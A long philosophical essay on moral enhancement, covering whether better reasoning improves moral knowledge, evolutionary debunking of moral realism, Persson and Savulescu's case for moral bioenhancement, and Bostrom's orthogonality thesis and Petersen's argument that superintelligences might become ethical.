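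Mill's other two arguments are about the value of thinking for oneself. The first is that it is good to reach a moral view through one's own deliberation, which people seldom do when nobody disagrees. The second is that it is bad to have one's will replaced by another person's. If Alex punches Ben because she dislikes him, she is responsible in a way she would not be if Carlos were controlling her mind. These may be good reasons to leave people's values alone, but they would apply even if the enhancer's values were all true. Only the argument from fallibility concerns whether direct enhancement would improve moral knowledge.

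Schaefer also counts it as direct enhancement if someone who wants more altruism trains people in whichever style of reasoning makes them altruistic, because the enhancer has chosen the reasoning for its conclusions. But an indirect enhancer, who does not look at conclusions, cannot fully verify that anyone's morals have improved. Researchers can check whether people contradict themselves less often. To check whether people's moral answers are better, researchers would have to compare those answers with their own, which raises the question of who is qualified to judge.

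### Seeing a case from someone else's side

In *Moral-Epistemic Enhancement* (2018), Norbert Paulo writes that moral philosophers rarely agree on what acting morally means, so he looks for a capacity whose value nearly all of them could accept. He thinks Schaefer and Savulescu's proposal is really about how people come to know what is right, and renames it accordingly. His own candidate for such a capacity is perspective-taking, which he defines broadly to include imagining how another person feels and imagining how you would feel in their place.

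Paulo argues that perspective-taking almost always makes a moral decision better informed, whatever moral theory the decision-maker holds. A utilitarian needs to know how much a policy hurts people, and someone who cares about respect needs to know what those people would find degrading. He is more cautious about treating empathy as a moral improvement in its own right. Austrian schools teach empathy in ethics classes, but he points out that school policy can be wrong, as it is where schools teach creationism. He also accepts that an unenhanced person will sometimes make a better decision than an enhanced one by following a lucky gut feeling.

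The "almost" matters for population ethics. Huemer blames the dislike of huge populations on the habit of imagining oneself in each world, which is a kind of perspective-taking. In Parfit's example, ten of the people in B never exist in A, so they have no perspective on A. Someone who vividly imagines the lives of everyone in both worlds still has to decide how, if at all, their absence from A matters.

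### Good reasoning from bad premises

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that he ought to turn Jim in, but when he gets the chance he can't do it, and he sees this as weakness. According to the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, Huck does the right thing because he acts on his sympathy rather than his reasoning. If he had been a better reasoner, he might have dismissed his friendship as a bias, followed his principles to their conclusion and sent Jim back.

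The programmer's phrase for this is "garbage in, garbage out". A simple model shows when the problem arises. Suppose a moral question has two possible answers, one of them right. A person starts from a premise that points to the right answer with probability *m*. With probability *v* they reason faithfully from the premise, and otherwise they get muddled and might as well toss a coin. Then:

reliability = *v*·*m* + (1 − *v*)·0.5

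| Chance that the premise is right (*m*) | Reliability when *v* = 0.6 | Reliability when *v* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

The formula is equivalent to 0.5 + *v*(*m* − 0.5), so better reasoning raises reliability when premises are right more than half the time and lowers it when they are right less often. If all moral questions resembled either the top or bottom row, improving everyone's reasoning would raise their overall reliability as long as more than 40% of the questions resembled the top row.

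Huck's situation is worse than the one in the bottom row because his sympathy makes his lapses more likely than a coin toss to lead him to do the right thing. If they do so 80% of the time and *m* is 0.3, raising *v* from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts his reliability from 0.50 to 0.35.

Schaefer and Savulescu reply first that logic is only one of the six capacities, and that the others would improve Huck's premises. His belief that slavery is acceptable probably rests on false claims about race, which better factual knowledge would correct. Empathy would give him a fuller sense of what Jim would suffer. Openness might make him more willing to overrule his sympathy, but also more willing to give up his town's morality, which he already has doubts about. In the model, these changes raise *m*. If *m* rose from 0.3 to 0.6 while *v* rose from 0.6 to 0.9, reliability in the coin-toss version would rise from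 0.38 to 0.59.

This is a good reply, and it suggests that improving someone's logic alone is the riskiest kind of enhancement. But it relies partly on avoiding bias, and avoiding bias in the narrower sense would not have helped much in Huck's town. Many of his neighbours believed that race was morally relevant, so by their own standards they were not biased.

Schaefer and Savulescu's second reply is that when people notice that their judgements conflict and give one up, they at least abandon a set of opinions that could not all be true. This holds even if they are as likely to give up the true judgement as the false one. Consistency could be expected to make things worse only if people systematically gave up the true belief. Schaefer and Savulescu see no good reason to think they would, since the most likely cause would be some bias, and reducing bias is already part of the programme.

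Giving up an inconsistent set of opinions is a limited gain. Suppose someone holds two contradictory beliefs, one true and one false, and drops one at random. Half of their beliefs on the matter were true before, and the one that remains has a 50% chance of being true. They gain a chance of being entirely right, but their average belief is no more likely to be correct. This matches the middle row of the table, where better reasoning makes no difference. The case for the programme therefore depends on the optimistic assumption that people who find a contradiction do better than chance at resolving it.

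Schaefer gives some grounds for this optimism. Huck's story is fiction, and it is memorable because it is unusual. In a more typical lapse, a person believes she ought to give a lot of money to charity but keeps it. People usually weigh more considerations when they deliberate than when they follow a passing inclination, so they have some reason to trust deliberation more.

Someone could object that most moral mistakes come from bad values, so better procedures would help only at the margins. Schaefer and Savulescu answer that nobody knows what share of mistakes comes from bad values, and that even deep values can be incoherent or ill-informed. They also think many apparent clashes of values are partly disputes about facts. People who argue about racism today, for example, mostly agree that it is bad but disagree about how common and how harmful it is. This is less encouraging for the questions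 that divide philosophers, who often agree on the facts.

### What if evolution supplied the premises?

The optimistic replies assume that nothing has pushed everyone's starting points in the wrong direction. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that this assumption is probably false if moral realism is true.

People in very different cultures tend to think that they have more duties to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Natural selection explains why, since creatures inclined to protect their young left more descendants than creatures inclined to attack them. In Street's account, people inherited basic tendencies to feel that something is called for, which chimpanzees seem to share, rather than finished moral beliefs. Those tendencies then influenced what people believe when they reflect. If humans had evolved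 to be more like lions, they might have seen little wrong with a male killing another male's cubs, and if they had evolved to be more like social insects, they might have valued their own survival only as a service to the colony. Street grants that the details are speculative.

Street asks realists how natural selection is related to the independent evaluative truths they believe in. If they say there is no relation, then evolution could have led our values to those truths only by luck, as wind and tide might carry a boat to Bermuda.

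Realists might instead say that natural selection favoured ancestors who could recognise evaluative truths. Street thinks this is bad science. Noticing a fire or a predator obviously helps people survive, but failing to notice an evaluative truth doesn't put anyone in similar physical danger. A simpler explanation is that valuing one's children made people look after them. The same kind of explanation accounts for the tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of one's own group, which many people now think is mistaken and which realists can hardly explain as a perception of moral truth.

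A defender of enhancement will probably say that reasoning can correct for all this. Street answers that people can examine one value judgement only by relying on other value judgements, and if evolution distorted all of them, people are "sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools". In the model, *m* may be low for everyone, and no increase in *v* will raise it.

Realists can point out that humans did not evolve to do astrophysics, yet they do it well. The ability to find moral truths may be a similar by-product of evolution. Street replies that astrophysics extends more basic abilities to discover what the physical world is like, which natural selection plausibly favoured. Moral discovery would need to extend a basic ability of its own, she argues, and an ability that specialised is no more likely to arise by chance than an eye.

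Street concludes that people should give up realism and keep their values. On one view she describes, a person has a reason to do something if they would judge so in reflective equilibrium. Evolution then cannot have made a person's whole set of values mistaken, since the truth depends on those values. Better reasoning would be what people need to find that truth, although creatures with different starting values might reach different truths. Her argument therefore seriously threatens the programme only if there are moral facts independent of people's values.

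### Realist replies

The philosopher William FitzPatrick thinks moral realists can reject the claim that evolution explains so much of what we believe about morality. *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?* (McKay, 2023) sets out his view before criticising it. When people are asked why they condemn the Taliban's treatment of girls, they cite its cruelty and the important opportunities it denies girls. FitzPatrick thinks they believe it is wrong because they understand these reasons, much as a trained mathematician believes a theorem because of its proof. In his view, evolution provided the raw mental abilities, but people then developed standards of inquiry that no longer depend on it. He concludes that evolutionary arguments "fall far short of their debunking ambitions".

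McKay objects that people need some sense of what makes an action wrong before they can recognise cruelty as a reason against it. If evolution supplied that sense, reflection never becomes independent of it. He imagines a scientist whose assistants give him bad data and assure him that careful reflection will still lead him to the right conclusions. Reflection might help if the scientist had good data from another source, but in ethics there may be no other source.

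Russ Shafer-Landau suggests that evolution probably did not distort beliefs with no obvious survival value, such as the belief that all people matter equally, so reasoners could build on these. McKay replies that such beliefs need some other source. If they arose by chance, there is no reason to trust them. If they came from culture, the difficulty is that beliefs also spread for reasons unrelated to their truth, for example because they encourage large families or the conquest of neighbours.

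Another reply is to ask how the debunker knows that natural selection pushed people away from the moral truth, since showing this requires some idea of what the truth is. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, argues that no plausible version of the debunking argument can trouble realists without turning into a much more general scepticism. If the debunker lets us use our moral beliefs, many of them look fine, since caring for children does seem good. If the debunker forbids us to use any of them because we cannot check them independently, the demand for independent checks would also threaten perception and memory, which we cannot check without using them.

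The debunker can say that perception is different, because creatures that misperceived predators tended to be eaten. That is a real difference, but biologists relied on perception to discover it. McKay also thinks that appealing to moral intuitions here is like a colour-blind person appealing to their colour vision. But a colour-blind person has independent evidence that their vision is faulty, and it is less clear that anyone has such evidence about moral intuition as a whole. The argument seems to leave realists unable to show that *m* is above one half, but it does not show that *m* is below one half. How much realists should expect from better reasoning depends on how much they already trust ordinary moral judgement.

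### Would a different kind of mind start from better premises?

Even if human starting points are the problem, changing them would not necessarily improve our values. A new cognitive architecture could remove tendencies that served only our ancestors' reproduction, such as the preference for one's own group. But Street's lions and social insects have different starting points from ours, and nobody thinks that difference alone makes their values better. Someone would also have to choose the new tendencies, and the people choosing would themselves have evolved, as McKay says of the ancestors who chose which norms to hand down.

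Two changes imagined earlier get different results on this test. One of them, proportionate sympathy, would be a direct enhancement, with all the risks that Schaefer describes, because a designer would build it only if they already believed that a million deaths are a thousand times worse than a thousand. Schaefer leaves emotional enhancement off his list of indirect methods for a related reason. It is hard to say which emotions are working properly without first deciding which moral conclusions they should produce.

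The other change was a sense that registers another animal's pain. This looks more like empathy or better eyesight, since people would learn something about the animal but not what to do about it. A farmer who found that a common practice hurt animals far more than he had thought would have a more accurate factual premise, whatever his moral theory.

Even giving someone a new sense may not be neutral, depending on what the sense conveys. Street suggests that a sensation counts as pain only if the creature feeling it is moved to make it stop. Some patients report that after certain drugs or operations they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. An implant that displayed the intensity of an animal's pain as a number would only inform its user, while one that made the user feel the pain would also create an urge to end it. The user would understand the animal better, but would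 also have acquired a motive without reasoning their way to it. A realist who already believes that animal pain matters will call that motive an improvement, while one who doubts it can call it a bias.

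## The view that intelligence does not supply good motives or values

Most cognitive enhancements would not come with a motive, unlike an implant that made its user feel an animal's pain. A drug that sharpened someone's reasoning might convince them that they ought to give more to charity without making them any less attached to their money. Sceptics about cognitive enhancement make two claims that people easily confuse. One is that knowing what is right does not make people do it. The other is that reasoning cannot establish what anyone should want in the first place, so a mind could be extremely intelligent and still have terrible values.

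### More knowledge in the wrong hands

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu published the best-known argument from the gap between knowing and doing in 2008. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes its five steps before attacking them. They are roughly these:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, lets small groups and even individuals harm millions of people.
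3. In a population as large as ours, a few people will want to do this unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. Nobody can yet bring about such a large moral improvement, and nobody is likely to soon.
5. So scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the danger until effective moral enhancement exists.

If one person in a hundred million would cause mass death given the means, a world of eight billion contains eighty such people. Teaching everyone more biochemistry does not change that number, but it makes those people more capable of causing harm. Persson and Savulescu therefore want people to become more altruistic and more just, with the help of drugs or genetic changes if education is not enough. They think such methods should be compulsory if any prove safe and effective.

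Harris calls the claim that harming is easier than helping absurd. He cites Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in December 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. Schuringa may have saved nine times as many people as a gunman had killed at Virginia Tech in 2007, in about the same time. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that almost any driver could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, while few people ever get the chance to save that many. They add that a person needs countless conditions to stay alive, and removing any one of them is enough to kill. They seem right that harming is easier.

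Harris has better objections. The astronomer Martin Rees has warned that mere incompetence could cause a catastrophe. Better thinking might help prevent that, but better morals would not. Moral enhancement would also reduce malevolence without eliminating it. Halving a group of eighty would-be mass murderers would still leave forty, and Persson and Savulescu themselves say that a very few are enough to cause a catastrophe. Delaying cognitive enhancement would mean that people go on dying of diseases that cleverer researchers might have learned to cure.

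### Is prejudice a mistake or a motive?

Harris also argues that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement. Thomas Douglas had suggested that people might become morally better if they felt certain emotions less, such as a strong aversion to some racial groups. Harris thinks this aversion rests on false beliefs and reckless generalisations, which education and clearer thinking can correct, and he doubts that it is like a fear of spiders. He credits education, public disapproval and the law with a dramatic fall in racism over the past century. A drug that dulled aversions might also dull some that are necessary for morality, such as the horror people feel at someone who tortures their loved ones.

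Persson and Savulescu agree that knowledge helps against racism, but they do not think that seeing through a prejudice removes every hostile reaction. They suspect that hostility to outsiders often survives beneath a tolerant surface and returns when resources become scarce, and they cite the violence in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. They also quote Harris's own remark that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. More knowledge cannot cure this, since these people already know what they should do. In *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) add that neither therapy nor reasoning has made psychopaths care more about others. Douglas similarly argues in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* that even if everyone has the capacity to be moral, temptation often prevents people from using it, so there is a role for interventions that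 do not work through reasoning.

Part of Harris's resistance comes from his view of freedom. He thinks there is no virtue in doing what one must, so people have to remain able to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu reply that a person with stronger moral motives would be no less free than someone who is virtuous by nature. This part of the dispute concerns what makes conduct admirable and does not affect whether an enhanced person would know more.

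Persson and Savulescu give cognitive enhancement a large role in moral knowledge. In their 2017 paper, something counts as moral enhancement only if it strengthens a person's disposition to try, for its own sake, to do what they think they ought to do. They leave to reasoning the questions of whether justice means equality or getting what one deserves, whether concern for others should extend fully to animals, and whether letting someone die is as bad as killing them. They say that settling the argument about justice may require biomedical enhancement of people's reasoning. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, had already argued that effective moral enhancement by biological means presupposes moral reasoning. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, complains that their original paper did not highlight the difference between improving morality and making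 people more motivated to be moral.

That difference would have mattered to Jim in *Huckleberry Finn*. A drug that made Huck better at doing what he thought he ought to do would have led him to return Jim to slavery, while one that made him more altruistic would probably have protected Jim. Strengthening the first kind of motivation makes a person's conduct depend more on whether their moral beliefs are true, so it increases the need for moral knowledge.

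Weak motivation can also damage moral knowledge indirectly. Someone who does not want to give their money away has an incentive to look for arguments that they do not have to, and greater intelligence may help them find some. If they cared more about doing right, they might judge those arguments more fairly.

### Fenton's dilemma

Fenton's *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010) points out that Persson and Savulescu's remedy depends on the scientific progress they fear. Making people more altruistic by biological means would require major advances, which cognitive enhancement would probably speed up. Continuing the research would give the malevolent few better weapons, but stopping it would end humanity's hope of the moral improvement that was meant to save it.

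Fenton thinks the dilemma looks so bad only because Persson and Savulescu understate the benefits of science. They compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, and said it would be almost crazy to enter. Fenton answers that the gain is small only for people who already live well, and could be much larger for people who face disease, disability or failed crops. Staying out of the lottery is also risky. For example, unenhanced scientists and politicians may fail to deal with climate change in time, which could also threaten human survival.

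In their reply to Harris, Persson and Savulescu deny that they ever recommended putting science on hold. They had said that progress was worse in one respect, without judging whether it was worse overall. They have since argued that, as long as people cannot responsibly handle the means to end life on Earth, technological development has been for the worse overall since it first provided those means, around the middle of the twentieth century. They still want more research, accelerated by cognitive enhancement and partly directed at moral enhancement. This position is consistent, but it leaves people to live through the period that worried Fenton, when science has been enhanced but morals have not yet caught up.

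In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2022), Gordon and Ragonese proposed a way to make that period less dangerous. Regulators would first offer new cognitive enhancements only to researchers working on moral enhancement. Once those researchers had found a safe and effective moral enhancement, the public could have cognitive enhancement too, if they accepted moral enhancement first. The plan would reduce the number of enhanced people who might build weapons, but it relies on researchers with ordinary human flaws to recognise a moral improvement when they produce one.

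### Whether wisdom is a cognitive ability

Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, question whether anyone can aim at cognitive enhancement without also aiming at moral improvement. They think cognitive enhancement is by definition directed at cognitive flourishing, much as belief is directed at truth. Persson and Savulescu treat it as a way of gaining knowledge, but Carter and Gordon describe two people who have plenty of knowledge and still seem to lack some kind of wisdom. Derek has memorised so many sports statistics that he can hardly follow a conversation or make everyday decisions. He lacks practical wisdom, which is knowing how to live well. Matilda knows a lot of science and has learned how to live well from a columnist's list of advice, but she has never asked why any of the advice might be right. She lacks theoretical wisdom, a deep understanding of important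 subjects.

If a flourishing mind needs wisdom, and wisdom is a moral good, then anyone trying to improve minds is partly pursuing a moral good. Carter and Gordon argue that wisdom is a moral good because people cannot live well without knowing how, and because writers on wisdom generally hold that a wicked person cannot be wise. They add that moral improvement has a cognitive side. Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen emotions such as gratitude, and Martha Nussbaum holds that emotions are judgements, so that being angry with someone, for instance, is judging that they have wronged you.

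This reply to the worry about weapons succeeds mostly by redefining enhancement. Bostrom and Roache (2009), in *Smart Policy*, give a more common definition, in which cognitive enhancement extends the mind's core capacities by improving how it processes information. They list perception, attention, understanding and memory. A drug that improves memory fits this definition whether a nurse or a terrorist takes it. Carter and Gordon can say that the terrorist has not flourished cognitively, but that does not make him any less dangerous. They themselves say it would be implausible to claim that cognitive enhancement is enough for moral enhancement.

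Their point about wickedness has the same weakness. If only good people can count as wise, someone still has to find out whether better memory and reasoning make people wise. They cite Dennis Whitcomb for the observation that other writers treat wisdom and wickedness as incompatible, but Whitcomb does not accept that view himself.

However, Persson and Savulescu are open to a similar charge. Robert Sparrow argues in *Better living through chemistry* that biological manipulation of people's behaviour and dispositions counts as moral enhancement only on a controversial account of what it is to be more moral. Carter and Gordon's practical advice avoids both problems because it depends on evidence rather than on anyone's definition. They suggest asking which trait an intervention is meant to improve, how well it would work, whether it would lead people to treat each other better or worse, and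 whether it would make destructive technology more likely.

### Can anyone reason about what to want?

Even people who always did what they judged best might still judge terribly if reasoning cannot correct basic values. David Hume held that beliefs alone never move people to act. The belief that a building is on fire makes you leave only because you want to live. Reasoning can correct such beliefs and find ways to get what you want, but on Hume's view it cannot criticise your most basic wants. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger.

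Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives a short argument, which he calls "Hume's dilemma", for this view. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. A banker might stop pursuing wealth and devote herself to her friends. If she had a reason to change, she must have judged wealth by some further standard, such as happiness. That standard was her real final goal, and wealth was only an instrumental one. If she had no such reason, her goal changed but she learned nothing. Either way, she did not reason her way to a new final goal.

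Bostrom (2012) makes a similar claim about possible minds in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. His examples are artificial minds that want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, calculate the digits of pi forever, or make as many paperclips as possible. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which makes the thesis less surprising than it sounds, since these skills can be used to pursue any goal. Bostrom allows some exceptions, such as an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

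The thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate people by themselves. An agent with a strong enough desire for paperclips could still act on that desire, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, on which highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal that is not impossibly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. One of his arguments uses an oracle, a machine that accurately predicts what would happen if someone took a given action. Suppose an agent of ordinary intelligence who wants paperclips has one. The agent asks which of its options would lead to the most paperclips and takes that option. Together, the agent and the oracle amount to a superintelligence that wants paperclips. Anyone who thinks great intelligence rules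 out that goal has to explain why nobody could build the oracle, or why it would stop giving accurate answers when the questions were about paperclips.

Armstrong also considers the idea that every superintelligence humans could build would end up with one of a few goals, such as being moral. Designers with other goals would have strong reason to prevent this, and the idea is true only if all of them fail, including those who foresee the change. Armstrong thinks it very unlikely that they would all fail.

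These arguments are persuasive that intelligence can exist without good values, but they provide little evidence about how people's values usually change when they become more intelligent. Armstrong mentions that the morals of famous scientists have ranged from Darwin's humanitarianism to Newton's vindictiveness, but such examples cannot show whether intelligence improves people's values a little on average. People who take a cognitive enhancer also start out with human values, which are a tiny part of the range of possible values that Bostrom considers.

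### The coherent Caligula

Allan Gibbard offered a human example in a reply to the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard. As Petersen reports it, Gibbard thought there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise the suffering in the world. His beliefs and plans would not contradict one another. He may know more medicine than any doctor and use it to keep his victims alive so that they suffer longer.

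He would also do well on most of the six capacities that Schaefer and Savulescu want to improve. He is logical and well informed, and he has thought hard about what cruelty is. He understands vividly what torture feels like, which is why he chooses it. He lacks sympathy, but that is not on their list. He is not even biased by their narrower definition, because nothing he considers irrelevant sways him. He could be willing to change his mind if anyone showed him a mistake.

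It is not obvious what his mistake would be. There are three possibilities:

- **Blindness:** there is a moral truth that he ought not to cause suffering, and he fails to see it.
- **Indifference:** he sees this truth and is unmoved by it.
- **No truth:** there is nothing of the kind for him to see.

If Caligula is indifferent, he is not evidence against the hope that enhancement could produce moral knowledge. He might know the answer to every moral question, including whether B is better than A, and use that knowledge to pick the worst option each time. People would have good reason to fear him and to doubt that he would share his answers honestly, even though he had them. Some philosophers think such indifference is impossible, because anyone who fully understands that an act is wrong feels at least some motivation not to do it. They would have to say that Caligula is blind to the moral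 truth or that there is no moral truth.

If an intelligent agent can be blind to moral facts, then intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, is not enough for moral knowledge. Bostrom says that even if there are objective moral facts that motivate everyone who fully grasps them, an agent could be a superb planner and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Improving moral knowledge would then require identifying and enhancing that faculty. Sympathy is an obvious candidate, but choosing it because it discourages cruelty would be direct enhancement, with the risks that Schaefer describes.

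If there are no moral truths, as error theorists believe, then no improvement to Caligula's mind could give him moral knowledge. On a view like Street's, where a person's reasons depend on their own values, he might already know everything about what he ought to do, which would include torture.

The orthogonality thesis is compatible with all three possibilities. It is a good reason not to assume that a clever being will behave well, but it does not by itself show that intelligence cannot discover moral truths.

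### The Kantian reply

Kantians deny that a coherent Caligula is possible. They think that any being that acts for reasons is committed to morality, whatever it wants. Alan Gewirth's argument for this starts from the claim that anyone who acts has some purpose they consider worth pursuing. They need freedom and a basic level of well-being to pursue any purpose, so they must claim a right to both. They claim this right simply because they are agents with purposes. Other agents can claim it on the same ground, so it would be inconsistent to deny it to them. On this argument, Caligula contradicts himself when he denies it to his victims.

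If this argument worked, it would strengthen the case for cognitive enhancement, because better logic alone would lead people to a basic principle of morality. But Caligula can resist the step from needing freedom to claiming a right to it. He needs freedom to carry out his plans, and he can fight anyone who tries to lock him up without thinking that they ought to leave him free. He can see the matter as a contest that he intends to win. If he claims no right for himself, consistency does not require him to grant one to anyone else.

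Korsgaard offers a different argument, that a person who acts for reasons must value their own humanity and therefore everyone's. Petersen's own conclusion would follow easily if she were right, but Petersen calls this approach highly controversial. It would also leave many moral questions open. Cummiskey (2011), in *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, praises her account of why morality is rationally necessary and separately examines her reason for rejecting consequentialism. If the two can be separated, a reformed Caligula might know that he must respect other people without knowing whether B is better than A.

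### Future Tuesday Indifference

Parfit tried to show more directly that a final goal can be irrational. He imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, and he knows that he will be the one in pain. Parfit still thought his preference was irrational. If some final goals are irrational in themselves, maximising suffering might be one of them.

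Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at planning, and so highly intelligent in the sense that matters for the orthogonality thesis. Street went further in a later paper than the one on evolution, asking what life would be like for such a person. In Petersen's retelling, a woman called Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that when the day arrives she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against her Tuesday self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her Tuesday self will remember every detail of the plot. We can recognise this conflict with herself as a problem without appealing to an independent standard of what is worth wanting.

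Street wanted to defend the possibility of rational indifference to future Tuesdays, so she also described a case without the conflict. An odd evolutionary history might produce a person who still feels pain on Tuesdays but is calmly indifferent to it, so he can sensibly schedule his operations for Tuesdays. Petersen agrees that this person is coherent but thinks he has an ordinary aim, to avoid the distress that pain normally causes.

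Street's account explains much of what seems wrong with Parfit's man, though perhaps not all of it. Suppose that on Monday he takes a pill that will cause him agony on Tuesday, and nothing can reverse its effects. He needs no thugs, because his Tuesday self cannot interfere, but the choice still looks foolish. Street can reply that the man's Monday and Tuesday selves are in conflict even if only one of them can act.

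Caligula has no such conflict. He wants suffering every day of the week and never regrets causing it, so if his goal is irrational, it must be for a different reason than Hortense's. Even if Parfit was right that some goals are irrational in themselves, people would still have to rely on their own judgement to decide that cruelty is one of them.

### Petersen's argument from vague goals

Petersen also replies to Hume that final goals are seldom as definite as the dilemma assumes. For example, the machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has to determine whether staples count, and whether a paperclip counts if it is only 20 nanometres long and could never hold paper. It also has to determine whether paperclips still count once it has turned everyone who might use them into more paperclips. No programmer could answer all such questions in advance, so the machine would have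 to work out what its goal was. This is more than a search for means, because the machine needs some answers before it can determine what the means are for.

People face the same problem. A mother who wants to treat her two children fairly may spend years deciding whether that means spending the same on each or giving more to the one who struggles. She seems to be working out what her goal is, rather than just looking for a means to it or exchanging it for another final goal. Specificationism is the view that practical reasoning often consists in making vague ends more specific in this way. On this view, the mother can test each version of her goal by how well it fits with her other goals and with what she believes about her children. This coherence gives her a standard, so she can learn something, but Petersen thinks it is too formal to count as a final goal itself.

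This is a good answer to Hume's dilemma, and it does not depend on anything about machines. It makes reasoning about values look much like the search for reflective equilibrium. It also means cognitive enhancement could change what people want for its own sake by helping them compare more versions of their goals and notice more conflicts.

Petersen argues that a superintelligent machine with complex goals would probably become ethical. He starts from Bostrom's observation that an agent usually has reason to keep its final goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still has them. Software can copy itself, split in two and swap memories, so there may be no sharp difference between the machine's future self and a descendant that shares its goals. Petersen applies the same reasoning to the machine's predecessors. Its designers gave it goals to serve their own, just as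 it would do with its successors, so it should interpret its goals in the light of what they wanted. If they told it to make paperclips, for example, they presumably wanted useful ones. The designers have predecessors too, and the designers' goals are not sharply separate from other people's. The machine would therefore end up looking for coherence among everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

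The weakest step in Petersen's argument is the move from successors to predecessors. An agent has a clear reason to care what its successors want, because they can advance or ruin its projects, but that reason does not apply to what its predecessors wanted. A violinist may know that her father raised her to run the family hotel, and understand why, without wanting to run it. The designers' wishes are evidence of what they meant by "paperclip", but this gives the machine a reason to make useful paperclips only if it already wants to do what they meant. Petersen says that learning its predecessors' goals is at least highly relevant to an agent's learning its own, and may be the same thing. His conclusion needs something close to the stronger claim, but he gives little argument for it.

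Petersen also admits that a machine might have a goal simple enough to need no interpretation. For example, a programmer could perhaps specify a paperclip's exact alloy, shape and size. Allowing for all this, he puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%.

Becoming more coherent would not do much to improve Caligula's values. His goal of causing suffering is vague too, since he has to decide whether an hour of agony is worse than a month of toothache and whether the suffering of animals counts. But he could answer these questions carefully and become a more consistent sadist. Reasoning of this kind improves people's values only if they already care about something good, however vaguely. Most people do, so better reasoning might improve their values considerably. Still, two mothers who both want to be fair could reason well and disagree about what is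 fair.

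## Would enhanced agents come to agree?

When two mothers reason well and still disagree about what is fair, a moral realist can say that at least one of them is mistaken. Philosophers who define moral truth as whatever an ideal judge would think or want may not be able to say this, because if two ideal judges would disagree about a question, there may be no truth about it for an enhanced mind to discover. It therefore matters a great deal for their view whether minds come to agree as they approach the ideal.

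### Truth as the verdict of an ideal judge

Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* reports that Firth thought any plausible description of this observer would be "a partial description of God". According to a summary from the Swiss university EPFL, the observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine everything, has no personal stake, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise normal. Firth left out moral knowledge because it would be circular to define right acts as those approved by someone who knows which acts are right.

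Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value* (first published in 1989), defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it. A smoker who is trying to quit wants a cigarette but doesn't want to want one, so he doesn't value it. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that Lewis's ideal conditions consist of a thorough imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question. In Lewis's definition, "we" refers to everyone who shares the speaker's disposition, which in the extreme case is the speaker alone.

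Michael Smith made a bolder claim in the same symposium, Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). He held that an act is right if you would want to do it after deliberating according to certain principles of reason, and that every rational creature who deliberated this way would share that desire. One candidate principle is that there is something to be said for relieving someone's pain if you can. On his view, someone who accepted this but felt no desire to help would be irrational, much like someone who wants to get fit but has no desire to do anything that would achieve it.

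Smith wanted morality to bind every rational creature because we think people who care nothing for justice are making a mistake. A person who grew up in Leningrad may love the city, but it would be absurd for them to disapprove of a Berliner for loving Berlin. If caring about justice were like loving Leningrad, we could dislike people who didn't care about justice, but we couldn't say they were mistaken. Smith admitted there may be no principles that bind every rational creature. In that case, either every claim that an act is right is false, or people should revise their idea of rightness.

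In *The Moral Problem*, Smith said that there was reason for some confidence that the desires of fully rational creatures would converge, and that claims about what people have reason to do can be true only if they would. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, argues that Smith gives inadequate support for both claims. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, now rejects his earlier account of what makes basic desires open to rational criticism and looks for a better one in the nature of agency. Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, uses this approach to defend two moral principles, one similar to a duty-based principle and the other to a consequentialist one, which people have to weigh against each other. Two people could accept both principles and still disagree about a case, unless something about agency also fixes the weights.

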